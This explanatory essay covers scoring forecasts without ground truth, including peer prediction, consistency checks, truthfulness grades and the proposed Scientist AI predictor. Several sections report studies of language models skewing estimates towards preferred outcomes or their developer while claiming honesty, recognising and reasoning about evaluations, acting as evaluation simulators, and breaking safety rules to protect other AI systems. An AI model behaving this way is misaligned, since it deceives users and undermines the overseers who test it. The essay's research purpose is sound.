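# Truthfulness guarantees and accuracy tracking in scores without ground truth, when the predictor is not strategic

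## What does it mean to score a forecast that never resolves?

A forecast assigns a probability to a statement about the world, and we usually judge it against the ground truth, such as an election result or a rainfall measurement. For some questions, the ground truth never arrives or arrives too late to be useful. Economists, statisticians and machine learning researchers have built scores for these cases, which they compute from other people's reports on the same question or from how well one forecaster's answers to related questions fit together. Much of the theory behind these scores concerns people who want a high score, usually because they are paid for it. Researchers have proved that, under certain conditions, such people do best by answering honestly. But the same scores can also grade a world model, a system that assigns probabilities to statements about the world, and a world model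 may produce its answers without regard to how they are scored. It is unclear how useful proofs about reward-seeking people are for such a model. It may matter more whether the score goes up when the forecasts get more accurate.

### A forecast with no outcome

Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) is a survey on a question of this kind. Over ten weeks, 54 of the company's "Superforecasters", whose accuracy placed them in the top 1–2% of more than 100,000 forecasters, put probabilities on what caused the pandemic. Together they gave 74% to natural zoonosis (a direct infection from a wild or farmed animal), 25% to an accident in biomedical research and 1% to anything else. Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's survey, *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, covered 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists from 47 countries.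 Their averages, according to the news site Medical Brief, were 77%, 21% and 2%.

Nobody can say which of the two groups forecast better. When the World Health Organization published its expert group's report on the virus's origins (WHO, 2025), the group still lacked much of the information it needed to evaluate every hypothesis. Axios' *We'll probably never know how COVID originated* (2026) adds that no one has identified the first infected person. Most members of the WHO group later wrote, in Nature's *COVID's origins*, that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. Grading the forecasters against that conclusion would only measure how far they agree with another set of experts, because the forecasters had been reading much the same kind of evidence.

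The claim that this question will never resolve is itself a forecast. The Superforecasters named evidence that would change their minds, such as an ancestor virus or a definitive animal host, and some of it could still turn up.

Outcomes can be unavailable for other reasons too. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) lists those that matter for reviews and ratings. There may be no objective outcome, as with the "quality" of a product. The facts may exist but stay private, such as how often an owner's machine breaks down. The outcome may depend on the report, as when a committee member can make her negative rating of an applicant come true by vetoing him. Or the outcome may arrive too late to be an incentive for anyone answering today.

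### Scoring when the answer does arrive

A scoring rule takes a forecast and the outcome and returns a number. The best-known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each possible answer, take the gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for the answer that came true, 0 for the others), square it, and add up the squares. Lower is better in this form. If the pandemic had a natural origin, Good Judgment's panel scores

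(1 − 0.74)² + (0 − 0.25)² + (0 − 0.01)² ≈ 0.13,

and the surveyed scientists score about 0.10, which is slightly better. If a research accident caused it, the panel scores about 1.11 and the scientists about 1.22. The ranking flips with the one fact that nobody has.

What makes the Brier score more than a convenient formula is that it is proper. A proper scoring rule is one whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true probability. For a yes-or-no question one can keep just the squared error on "yes". Suppose the forecaster believes "yes" has probability *q* and reports *r*. The expected penalty is then

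*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)².

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero exactly when *r* = *q*. If the forecaster believes the probability is 74%, the expected penalty is 0.19 for an honest report, 0.26 for a report of 100% and 0.25 for a report of 50%.

Many reasonable-looking rules fail this test. One such rule sets the score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A forecaster who believes an event has a 74% chance would then expect a score of 0.62 from reporting 74% and 0.74 from reporting 100%, so the rule rewards overconfidence. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn against the same rule for forecasts of continuous quantities, "despite its intuitive appeal".

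Their 2007 review article also describes two uses of proper scoring rules. The first is elicitation, where paying a forecaster by the score gives it a reason to think carefully and say what it believes. The second is measurement. A weather service can rank forecasting procedures by their average score on the same set of days. A statistician can also fit a model by choosing the parameters with the best average score on past data. Under the usual conditions, those parameters approach the true ones as the data grow, even though the model has no incentives to respond to. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a statistical model, is the special case where the score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the outcome.

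The formula above shows that honesty minimizes the forecaster's expected penalty when *q* is the forecaster's belief. If *q* is instead the actual chance of the event, the same formula shows that the expected penalty grows with the squared distance between the forecast and that chance. As long as the outcome is available, the formula justifies the score both as an incentive for honesty and as a measure of accuracy, so there is little reason to ask which of the two one is relying on. Without the outcome, the incentive and the measure need separate arguments.

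### Scores from other people's reports

Peer prediction means scoring one respondent by how well its report predicts or matches the reports of others. Miller and colleagues coined the name with product ratings in mind. The obvious method, rewarding agreement, fails in their worked example. A product is equally likely to be good or poor. A good product gives 85% of its buyers a good experience, and a poor one gives 45% of them a good experience. A buyer who has a bad experience should lower her opinion of the product, but she should still give the next buyer about a 54% chance of a good experience. If she is rewarded for agreement, she will therefore report a good experience that she never had.

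Miller and colleagues score a buyer's report against another buyer's rating, which takes the place of the outcome. A central body uses her report to calculate the probability that the other buyer says "good", then applies a proper scoring rule to that probability once the other rating is in. A report of "bad" implies a 54% chance that the other buyer says "good", and a report of "good" implies 71%. The disappointed buyer believes the chance is 54%, so her expected score is highest when she truthfully reports "bad". Under the logarithmic rule, it is −0.69 if she is honest and −0.75 if she lies.

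The argument assumes that the other buyer is also honest. Miller and colleagues therefore prove that truth-telling is an equilibrium, meaning that honesty is each respondent's best policy if the others are honest, though there may be other equilibria. The method also requires the central body to know in advance how one buyer's experience relates to another's. Later researchers avoided this requirement in two main ways, according to *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024). Some give respondents many similar tasks and learn the relationship from their reports. Others, following Drazen Prelec's 2004 work, ask each respondent to predict the others' answers.

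The 54 Superforecasters split over the cause of the pandemic, and the split hardened during their discussion. A score for plain agreement would mark down the ten who thought a research accident most likely, whatever the true cause was. A proper peer prediction score would avoid the crudest form of this mistake, but it would need a model of how one panelist's private evidence relates to another's. After the panelists had shared more than 750 comments, it is unclear how much of their evidence was still private.

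### Scores from consistency

A score can also use one forecaster's answers alone. A consistency check tests whether the probabilities a forecaster gives to related questions obey the laws of probability. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applies ten such checks to forecasts by language models. The simplest, negation, requires the probabilities of a statement and its opposite to add up to 1. Another, consequence, requires that if one event implies a second, the first is not rated more likely than the second. Others involve conditional probabilities; for example, the probability of *P* multiplied by the probability of *Q* given *P* must equal the probability that both happen.

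Paleka and colleagues measure violations with an idea from betting. Suppose a forecaster gives both the Republicans and the Democrats a 60% chance of winning the same US presidential election, and is willing to trade at those prices. Someone can sell it a one-dollar ticket on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20, and pay out at most one dollar. The guaranteed profit measures how incoherent the forecaster is. Paleka and colleagues assume a market maker that makes this profit larger for errors near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 50% and 60% for a statement and its opposite score about 0.01, while 89% and 1% score nearly 0.06, although both pairs add up to ten points away from 100%. The larger score seems right, since a forecast of 1% is a much stronger claim than a forecast of 50%.

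One can run such a check the same day, on a question about 2028 or about 2019, but a forecast can pass it without being accurate. Good Judgment's 74%, 25% and 1% pass because they add up to 100%, and they would still pass if we swapped the first two figures, making an accident the most likely outcome.

### Two different things to ask of a score

A scoring method is incentive compatible if a respondent who wants a high score does best by reporting honestly. We prove this from assumptions about what respondents know and want. Peer prediction is incentive compatible in the conditional form described above. Consistency checks alone are not, because every coherent set of probabilities gets the top score, so a respondent who cares only about the score can report any of them.

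Statistical validity is the degree to which a score rises with accuracy over a stated set of predictors and questions. The definition doesn't involve what the predictors want. Estimating validity requires some questions that did resolve. Paleka and colleagues, for example, measure the correlation between consistency and Brier scores for a range of forecasters on questions with known answers. The set must be stated because the aim is always to apply the result to questions that have no answers, and the correlation could be different there.

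Neither property follows simply from the other. Miller and colleagues point out that if respondents earn nothing, honesty is as good a policy as any other. However, a score that is zero for everybody measures nothing. Scoring by plain agreement rewards the disappointed buyer for lying, but it could still be a decent guide to accuracy in a group whose members answer honestly anyway and are mostly right.

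Incentives came first because the respondents were people. Miller and colleagues, who had in mind eBay traders, restaurant guides, journal referees and admissions committees, name two obstacles. Forming an opinion takes effort that mostly benefits somebody else, and raters have reasons to misreport, from niceness to fear of retaliation. A payment can address both, and later theory also relies on payments. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) explicitly assumes that the designer can pay respondents, that a respondent's satisfaction rises in proportion to the payment, and that she has no other stake in what she reports. Points or course grades can replace money if people value them. In many of these applications, an honest report was also the most one could ask for, since there may be no fact about a restaurant's ambience beyond what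 the diners felt.

Measurement has since become a purpose in its own right. Lu and colleagues say that their peer prediction scores can assess the quality of written reviews as well as motivate reviewers, and they tested this by replacing human reviews of scientific papers with machine-written ones. The average score fell, and it fell further for GPT-3.5 than for the stronger GPT-4. The test depends on the assumption that the human reviews were the best of the three. Still, the result is about how the score varies with quality, and it didn't require any reviewer to respond to a reward.

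A score's effect on a world model depends on whether it is used for evaluation or training. In pure evaluation, someone scores forecasts that the model has already made and perhaps uses the scores to choose between models. The choice of scoring rule doesn't affect those forecasts. In training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to raise the score, so the rule changes the model's forecasts even though the model is not strategic. If the score is proper and computed from real outcomes, these adjustments push the forecasts towards the truth, as they do when a statistician fits a model. If the score measures agreement with other forecasters, the algorithm favours changes that bring the model closer to them, even if they are wrong.

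## What makes a predictor non-strategic, and do current models qualify?

A score can serve as a pure measurement only if the predictor ignores it. A predictor is strategic to the extent that its answers would change if the score, or the effects of the answers, changed while the question and the evidence stayed the same. This definition does not depend on what a model wants, which nobody can reliably find out. One can test for strategic behavior by asking the same question twice with different stakes and comparing the answers.

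The definition applies to the finished predictor, so a scoring rule's effect on training doesn't count. A non-strategic predictor can also be inaccurate, as a broken thermometer is. The definition needs an exception for forecasts that change what they forecast, such as a published warning about a bank that sets off a run on it. An honest forecaster has to take that effect into account because it bears on what is true. The definition only rules out preferring an answer for what it earns or causes.

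### A predictor with no stake in its answers

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe how one might build the Scientist AI Predictor, which is non-strategic by design. Several of them work at LawZero, a non-profit research organisation that Bengio founded.

The design first converts every item of training data into a statement that is either true or false. It stores direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts, and almost everything else as a record that somebody said something, with the source and the date. If the Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the system records that the society made this claim in 2025. The record is true even though the claim is false. Bengio and colleagues call this conversion *epistemic contextualization*.

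Whether the claim itself is true becomes a latent statement, one that the training data don't contain as an observation. A component called the Explainer proposes latent statements that might account for a record, and it must always include the statement that the source's claim is true. The predictor then gives each latent statement a probability. The system's conclusion about the Earth is the probability it gives the relevant latent statement, which differs from its prediction of what the society would say.

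The training target is a Bayesian posterior. One starts with a prior, *P*₀, which spreads probability over possible causal models of the world and favours those with shorter descriptions. One then updates it on the dataset *D*ₙ:

*P*ₙ(·) = *P*₀(· | *D*ₙ).

Training minimizes an objective *J*, which is zero if the predictor gives exactly the posterior's answers and positive otherwise. The posterior can be wrong if the data are thin or misleading. But the prior and the data completely determine its answers, so a preference about the answers' effects cannot influence them.

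Training could still introduce such a preference on the way to the target, so Bengio and colleagues also require *consequence-invariant training*. Nothing in the objective, the update rule or the choice between checkpoints (saved versions of the predictor) may favour a predictor because of the effects its answers would have once people use them. Even ordinary quality control can break the rule about checkpoints. If engineers released ten checkpoints for a month each and kept the one with the smallest forecasting errors, a checkpoint whose forecasts nudged events towards what they predicted would have an advantage. Developers who choose between finished models by score create a similar pressure. The design therefore lets engineers compare checkpoints only on the fixed dataset. They can add what happened after release to the data for a later training run, where it is treated like any other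 evidence.

The requirement can also be stated mathematically. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike, for any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the symmetry with a marker that moves left or right along a line, where published forecasts affect the odds of each move. Left and right are interchangeable, so a predictor that respects the symmetry can't push the marker towards +5 from every starting point. If it pushes towards +5 from one position, it must push equally hard towards −5 from the mirror-image position. It could still push the marker towards 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 where it is.

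### The safety bound

Since training won't reach the posterior exactly, Bengio and colleagues ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous predictor along the way. They assume that the surrounding software includes a guardrail, which withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. A predictor is dangerous if using it, even behind this guardrail, raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a set limit compared with never answering. At every step of training,

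probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If we sort randomly initialized predictors into bands with similar values of *J*, the predictors in each band are about equally far from the posterior. *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band. *C* is a limit on how much training can multiply the dangerous fraction within any band. For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training raises this at most a thousandfold, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

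If *C* is finite, the proof takes a few lines of algebra. Showing that *C* and *R* are small is harder. Bengio and colleagues consider a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. Suppose that seriously harming 100 users takes 100 critical replies to each, so that the predictor must wrongly pass 10,000 replies. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the dangerous fraction would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, the figure offers little reassurance, because a predictor that underrates one kind of psychological harm could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. As for *C*, they argue that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident.

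In practice, neither number can be computed directly. A search that found many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. The bound also covers less than scoring requires, because a predictor that shifts its forecasts by a few points because of their effects is strategic, but it isn't dangerous in this sense unless the shifts add up to the specified harm.

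Bengio and colleagues specify requirements for a system that doesn't exist yet. They give no algorithm for contextualizing data. Their accuracy results hold in the limit of unlimited data and computation, and assume that training converges on the posterior. They leave open how the plain-language ban on consequence-based signals relates to the mathematical version, which they admit is hard to verify from a predictor's behaviour. Even a predictor that matched the posterior exactly would be safe only if the posterior reflected the relevant hazards, which depends on the data.

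### What ties latent statements to the evidence

Part of the objective is a score without ground truth. Nothing in the training data shows whether a latent statement is true, but the objective still penalizes inconsistent probabilities for such statements. If the Explainer produces a plausible-looking argument that doesn't support its conclusion, the probabilities along the argument will be inconsistent and the loss will rise. Like the consistency checks described earlier, this penalty doesn't rule out probabilities that are consistent but wrong.

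As a safeguard, latent statements must also explain the records. If many papers and databases report that a compound has a certain property, a single latent fact can explain all these reports, their translations and the laboratory measurements. If the statement had some other meaning inside the network, it might fit some of the records but generally not all of them, and the full explanation would be longer. Bengio and colleagues add that people's beliefs usually have causes in the world, so a model that includes the underlying facts should explain what people say better than one that includes only their words.

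They treat these points as assumptions and propose tests, such as checking whether probabilities stay the same when a statement is paraphrased or translated. The assumptions look safest where there are many measurements. On the origin of COVID-19, by contrast, "the virus came from an animal" and "most virologists believe the virus came from an animal" predict many of the same published statements. Telling them apart requires other kinds of evidence, which are scarce. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to report uncertainty or abstain in such cases. That would be right, but the consistency penalty alone can't produce this behaviour, because confident probabilities can be just as coherent as uncertain ones.

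### Objections to the design

Training for accuracy could produce a network that contains an optimizer with its own goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that such an optimizer could do damage only through the predictor's answers. If those answers match the posterior exactly, the optimizer has no influence. Otherwise, it needs a coordinated pattern of errors on safety questions, which the objective penalizes because training must include such questions. The reply therefore depends on *R* and *C* being small. Bengio and colleagues concede in an appendix that dangerous predictors could be much more common than hoped if the harmful errors lie in directions along which the objective barely changes.

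A network might also contain knowledge that it doesn't report. Training it to report this knowledge, including things its developers can't check, is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*. The Scientist AI design is meant to make reasoning explicit. The Explainer has to write its latent statements in ordinary language, the predictor has to assign them probabilities, and these probabilities feed into the forecast. A rationale that played no real part in the forecast should therefore reduce accuracy. This only works for knowledge that the network can express in words, and Bengio and colleagues accept that the problem remains partly unsolved.

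Forecasts that change what they forecast, the exception in the definition above, remain a difficulty. The predictor treats publication as an intervention on the world and estimates what would happen if the published number were *q*. The number *q* is suitable for release if the predictor's estimate, given that *q* is published, is also *q*. If no number meets this condition, the software can look for the one that comes closest. Several numbers may also meet it. Suppose that publishing a 5% chance of a bank failing keeps customers calm and the risk at 5%, while publishing 90% starts a run that raises the risk to 90%. Both forecasts are self-consistent. The software then chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit, and it may choose the less harmful one. So the published number can depend on its effects even if the predictor is non-strategic. Anyone who wants to measure the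 predictor should score its estimates before the software makes this choice.

### True answers and honest answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem of unreported knowledge in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. In their example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the linesmen wrongly report an offside and he follows them, his decision is honest but not truthful. Honesty and truthfulness coincide when the available information settles the question and the system is capable enough to use it.

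Rewarding correct answers does not guarantee honesty, because the evaluator who gives the reward can be wrong. A model trained on an engineer's judgements to label computer code as correct or faulty could learn to report whether the code is correct, or it could learn to report what the engineer would say. As long as the engineer makes no mistakes, both policies give the same answers and earn the same reward. They give different answers when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues call a system that gives the evaluator's best guess an *evaluation simulator*.

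Their impossibility theorem makes three assumptions:

- The reward depends on whether the answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes under the training conditions but would make some under other conditions.
- The training method is indifferent between all systems that perform optimally under the training conditions.

The method may therefore produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. A companion theorem shows that if evaluators do make mistakes during training, and those mistakes follow a learnable pattern, then under some technical assumptions every system that performs optimally in all conditions is an evaluation simulator.

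The impossibility theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It rules out certainty of honesty but doesn't give a probability of failure, and it doesn't cover methods that can tell one optimal system from another, perhaps by examining their internals. It also concerns single best guesses, whereas a world model reports probabilities. Friedl and colleagues say that their results apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI too. These results don't contradict the safety bound, which allows some chance of failure, but they suggest that the design could fail if the latent statement "*x* is true" came to mean "a reliable source would say *x*".

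An evaluation simulator can be entirely non-strategic. Its answers need not change with the stakes, because it is answering a different question from the one the user asked. Rewards at the time of answering do not fix this. Friedl and colleagues point out that the designer of an auction or a payment scheme takes people's goals as given and rewards honesty immediately. But a language model usually receives no reward for its answer to a user, so any honesty has to come from its training.

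### Do language models used as forecasters qualify?

Developers build today's language models very differently from the Scientist AI design. They train a model to predict human text and then adjust it with reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of answers that earn a high reward. Bengio and colleagues note that when the reward comes from human raters' preferences, it favours answers for their effects on people. This violates consequence-invariance, but it does not necessarily make the finished model strategic. Testing whether the model is strategic requires varying the stakes.

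*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models change their estimates when the estimates have consequences. In one task, the user asked for the single most accurate estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet with a friend. They would donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. Another version swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet should land on the good side half the time. The bias scores imply that GPT-5.6 did so about 58% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 90%. The Claude models often revised their estimates until they landed on the good side, while asserting in their reasoning that they were giving an honest answer.

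The bet is artificial, but a similar effect appeared in a more realistic forecast. A user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google. Some models took the question to be about the named company, which might justify part of the difference. Another question asked whether any company would reach artificial general intelligence with language models, so the same justification doesn't apply. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave more favourable answers when the prompt mentioned Anthropic.

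Betley and colleagues warn against using these results to rank models, because they developed most of the tasks on Claude models and because a model with no preference about the outcome will look unbiased. Many of the biases were also small. Still, the models' answers depended on the stated effects of those answers, so the models fail the dependence test whatever the reason.

The test works because researchers could change the bet or the company without changing the right answer. Many real questions don't allow this. If someone asks directly whether to invest in AI companies, the stakes are part of the question. Betley and colleagues suspect that the bias persists in such cases, but they have no neutral version of the question to compare with.

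A model can respond to being scored only if it has some sign that it is being scored. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Their measure is the probability that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. Results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model did best in each commercial family. The measurement is somewhat sensitive to the material, since all the judges in one comparison rated real sessions with Claude models as less test-like than those with GPT or Gemini models.

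Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognize a test when asked, not whether they tend to consider the possibility unprompted and act on it. They cite other evidence of that tendency. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In OpenAI's o3, reasoning about the test rather than the task emerged from reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities. Researchers have also changed models' safety-related behaviour by manipulating the internal signals associated with test awareness.

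This evidence doesn't show that forecasts change when a model recognizes a test, and neither *EvalDetectBench* nor *Value Leakage* varied the scoring rule. The closest result is from the donation task, where Betley and colleagues found that adding a note about an evaluation reduced the bias on average. If the same happens with forecasts, a recognizable benchmark will make a model look less strategic than it is with ordinary users.

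Assuming that a current language model is non-strategic would therefore be a mistake. The assumption may be nearly right for questions with no visible stakes, such as next month's rainfall, and badly wrong for others, so it needs to be checked for each model and kind of question.

### Strategic statements from a non-strategic model

Even a model trained without reinforcement learning can reproduce figures that other people chose strategically. Suppose a company that needs investors announces that its new drug has a 90% chance of approval, and hundreds of articles repeat the figure. A model that has only learned to predict text may well give 90% too. It passes the dependence test because it would give the same answer whatever the score. A model that someone has told to deceive in a fixed way would pass for the same reason.

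Imitation can also make a model fail the test. People's statements vary with their interests, and a model must learn this pattern to predict those statements well. When a prompt mentions an investment in the model's developer, the model may answer as a loyal employee would. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, suggest that imitating human drives could explain some of the misbehaviour of current systems, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems.

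Contextualization is meant to address this by changing the training data. The dataset would record that the company announced a 90% chance of approval, and the predictor would have to estimate the drug's actual chance separately, using the trial results and the company's record of past announcements. Ordinary training on text rewards a model for predicting the announcement, whether or not it learns to estimate the drug's chances.

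## What does a truthful-equilibrium guarantee say about a predictor that ignores rewards?

Suppose a model passes the dependence test: on some kind of question, its forecasts stay the same whatever the stakes. Part of a proof that honesty is an equilibrium still applies to this model. The proof includes inequalities about the score itself, which hold whatever produced the reports. The steps that describe people deciding what to say have no bearing on the model, because it was never going to lie for a better score.

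### Grades of truthfulness

Economists use "truthful" for guarantees of very different strength. In their models, each respondent receives private evidence, called a *signal*, and follows a *strategy*, a rule for turning the signal into a report. The honest strategy is to report the signal unchanged. A *relabelling* swaps the names of the signals, for example by reporting "good" for every bad experience and "bad" for every good one. The four grades of guarantee below come from Shnayder and colleagues' paper and from Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*.

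| Grade | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|
| Truthful | If the others are honest, no strategy has a higher expected score than honesty. |
| Informed truthful | No combination of strategies gives more than honesty by everyone, and any combination in which somebody ignores the evidence gives strictly less. |
| Strongly truthful | Honesty by everyone gives strictly more than any other combination, except that it ties with everyone applying the same relabelling. |
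| Dominantly truthful | No strategy has a higher expected score than honesty, whatever the others do. |

A scheme that Dasgupta and Ghosh published in 2013 shows how the grades differ. Two people answer several similar yes-or-no questions. Each gains a point if they agree on a shared question, and loses a point if her answer to one question matches the other person's answer to a different question. Shnayder and colleagues give an example in which both people see "yes" 40% of the time, both see "no" 30% of the time, and they see different answers the other 30%. If both are honest, they agree 70% of the time on shared questions and 50.5% of the time across different questions, so each expects 0.195 points. If both always say "yes", their answers always match in both comparisons, so each expects 0 points. If both report the opposite of what they see, each expects 0.195 points again.

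The scheme is therefore strongly truthful but not dominantly truthful. If only the other person swaps her answers, an honest respondent expects a score of −0.195 and would do better to swap too. Plain agreement doesn't reach even the lowest grade of truthfulness, as the disappointed buyer in Miller and colleagues' example showed.

### A proof based on mutual information

Kong and Schoenebeck reach the dominant grade by scoring each report on how much information it carries about a peer's report. For two quantities *X* and *Y*, the mutual information in bits is

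*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*) *P*(*y*))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero if *X* and *Y* are independent. It is one bit if they always agree on a question with even odds.

Let *X* be a respondent's signal, *R* her report and *Y* the peer's report. In the case of ordinary mutual information, the proof goes as follows:

1. She produces *R* from *X*, perhaps with the help of a die, but without seeing the peer's report. For anyone who already knows *X*, then, *R* adds nothing about *Y*. In symbols, *I*(*R*; *Y* | *X*) = 0.
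2. One can count the information that *X* and *R* jointly carry about *Y* in either order: *I*(*X*; *Y*) + *I*(*R*; *Y* | *X*) = *I*(*R*; *Y*) + *I*(*X*; *Y* | *R*).
3. The second term on the left is zero, and the last term on the right can't be negative. So *I*(*R*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*).
4. The right-hand side is her expected score for honesty. No strategy beats it, and since the argument assumes nothing about how the peer produced *Y*, this is true whatever the peer does.

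The inequality in step 3 is the *data-processing inequality*. It means that garbling a report, by adding noise or discarding information, can't raise its information about anything else. Kong and Schoenebeck prove this for a whole family of information measures. They also show that honesty is strictly better than any strategy other than a relabelling when at least one peer is honest and the signals meet a technical condition.

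The score in this proof depends on the full joint distribution of the reports, which nobody observes. Kong and Schoenebeck admit to some "wishful thinking" here, and then estimate the score from answers to a large number of similar questions. This version of the score can grade a predictor's record over comparable questions, but not a single forecast about a one-off event like the origin of COVID-19, for which there is no set of similar questions.

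### What the proof needs an agent for

Steps 1 to 3 don't depend on what anybody wants. The inequality holds whether *R* is a garbling of *X* because a respondent lied, because software rounded her answer to the nearest 10%, or because a model misread one document in ten.

Suppose a peer is right 80% of the time on questions with two equally likely answers, and a predictor is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the peer's. The predictor's score, the mutual information between its answers and the peer's, is 0.17 bits. If a faulty program then flips one answer in ten at random, the predictor's accuracy falls to 82% and its score to 0.11 bits, even though no one has a motive to misreport.

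Lu and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on reviews of scientific papers and businesses. They degraded the reviews in three ways, each of which removed information, and the average peer prediction score fell significantly in every case. Unlike their comparison of human-written and machine-written reviews, this test doesn't require assuming which review is better, because the worse one is a degraded version of the better one.

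Assumptions about an agent are needed only to conclude from the inequality that people will be honest, and a non-strategic predictor meets none of them. The respondent must want a high score and be able to work out which report will earn it. If the guarantee is only of the truthful grade, she must also expect the others to be honest. If there are several equilibria, including uninformative ones, respondents must settle on the honest one, which the informed and strong grades are meant to make the most attractive.

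However, some of these conditions have a counterpart that still matters. The peers' actual reports affect the predictor's score, even though its expectations about them don't. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh scheme, an accurate predictor gets a negative score if the peers' answers are reversed, perhaps because somebody coded "yes" as 0. The dominant grade is useful here because it holds for any peers. Even so, if the peers' reports are pure noise, every predictor's mutual information with them is zero.

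The two middle grades were designed to stop people from coordinating on lazy answers, but they also matter for measurement. If 95% of questions resolve to "no", a predictor that always says "no" will agree with well-informed peers almost all the time. A score for plain agreement rates this predictor highly, but the Dasgupta–Ghosh scheme gives it zero because its answers match the peers' answers to unrelated questions just as often.

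Liu and Guo (2020), in *Peer Loss Functions*, apply the theory where nobody has any incentives. They want to find a good classifier, a program that sorts items into two classes, when the available labels contain errors. They treat the classifier's outputs as one respondent's signals and the faulty labels as the peer's reports. The truthfulness guarantee then becomes a claim about how classifiers' scores compare. One of their theorems assumes a peer prediction score that would make honesty the best policy for the most accurate possible classifier. Under that assumption, no classifier that only distorts this one's output gets a better expected score against the faulty labels.

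In *Water from Two Rocks*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) make the same connection using mutual information. They use one method both to elicit forecasts that nobody can verify and to predict a hidden label by combining two views of the same data.

### Predictors that the inequality can't compare

Liu and Guo compare a classifier's output with distortions of it, which points to a serious limit of the inequality. It ranks two predictors only if one is a garbling of the other. This is the right comparison for an incentive proof, since a respondent can only report a garbling of her own signal. But someone choosing between two world models wants to compare systems that have different training data and make different mistakes, and usually neither is a garbling of the other.

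Suppose two predictors and a peer who is always right judge whether statements are true, and half of them are. Predictor A is right 80% of the time on both true and false statements. Predictor B says "yes" to half of the true statements and none of the false ones, so it is right 75% of the time. Ordinary mutual information with the peer is higher for B, at 0.31 bits against 0.28. Another of Kong and Schoenebeck's measures, the sum of the absolute differences between *P*(*x*, *y*) and *P*(*x*)*P*(*y*), is higher for A, at 0.60 against 0.50.

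Both measures satisfy the data-processing inequality, which proves that honest reporting scores at least as well as any other strategy. But they rank the predictors differently, and the truthfulness proofs can't show which ranking is right. The difference may be reasonable, since B would be more useful to someone who needs certainty before acting.

In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) use the data-processing inequality to explain why scores that resist manipulation also identify good work. Distorting a report lowers both its score and its quality. They add that this link between score and quality can fail if respondents add "shared but unhelpful overlap" instead of only processing their own evidence. They therefore treat the correlations they find as evidence only for the domains they tested.

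This failure can also occur without strategic behaviour. Step 1 of the proof assumes that a report is connected to the peer's report only through the respondent's evidence. If that evidence is taken to be what the predictor knows about the truth, a model that repeats the same false rumour as its peers shares information with them that is unrelated to the truth. The inequality still holds, but it concerns information about the peers' reports, and whether that is also information about the truth depends on how independent their errors are.

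### Right or wrong nine times out of ten

Relabelling a predictor's answers doesn't change their mutual information with the truth. If the truth is yes or no with even odds, a predictor that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits about it, and so does one that is right 10% of the time, because anyone who knows that the second predictor is usually wrong can reverse its answers.

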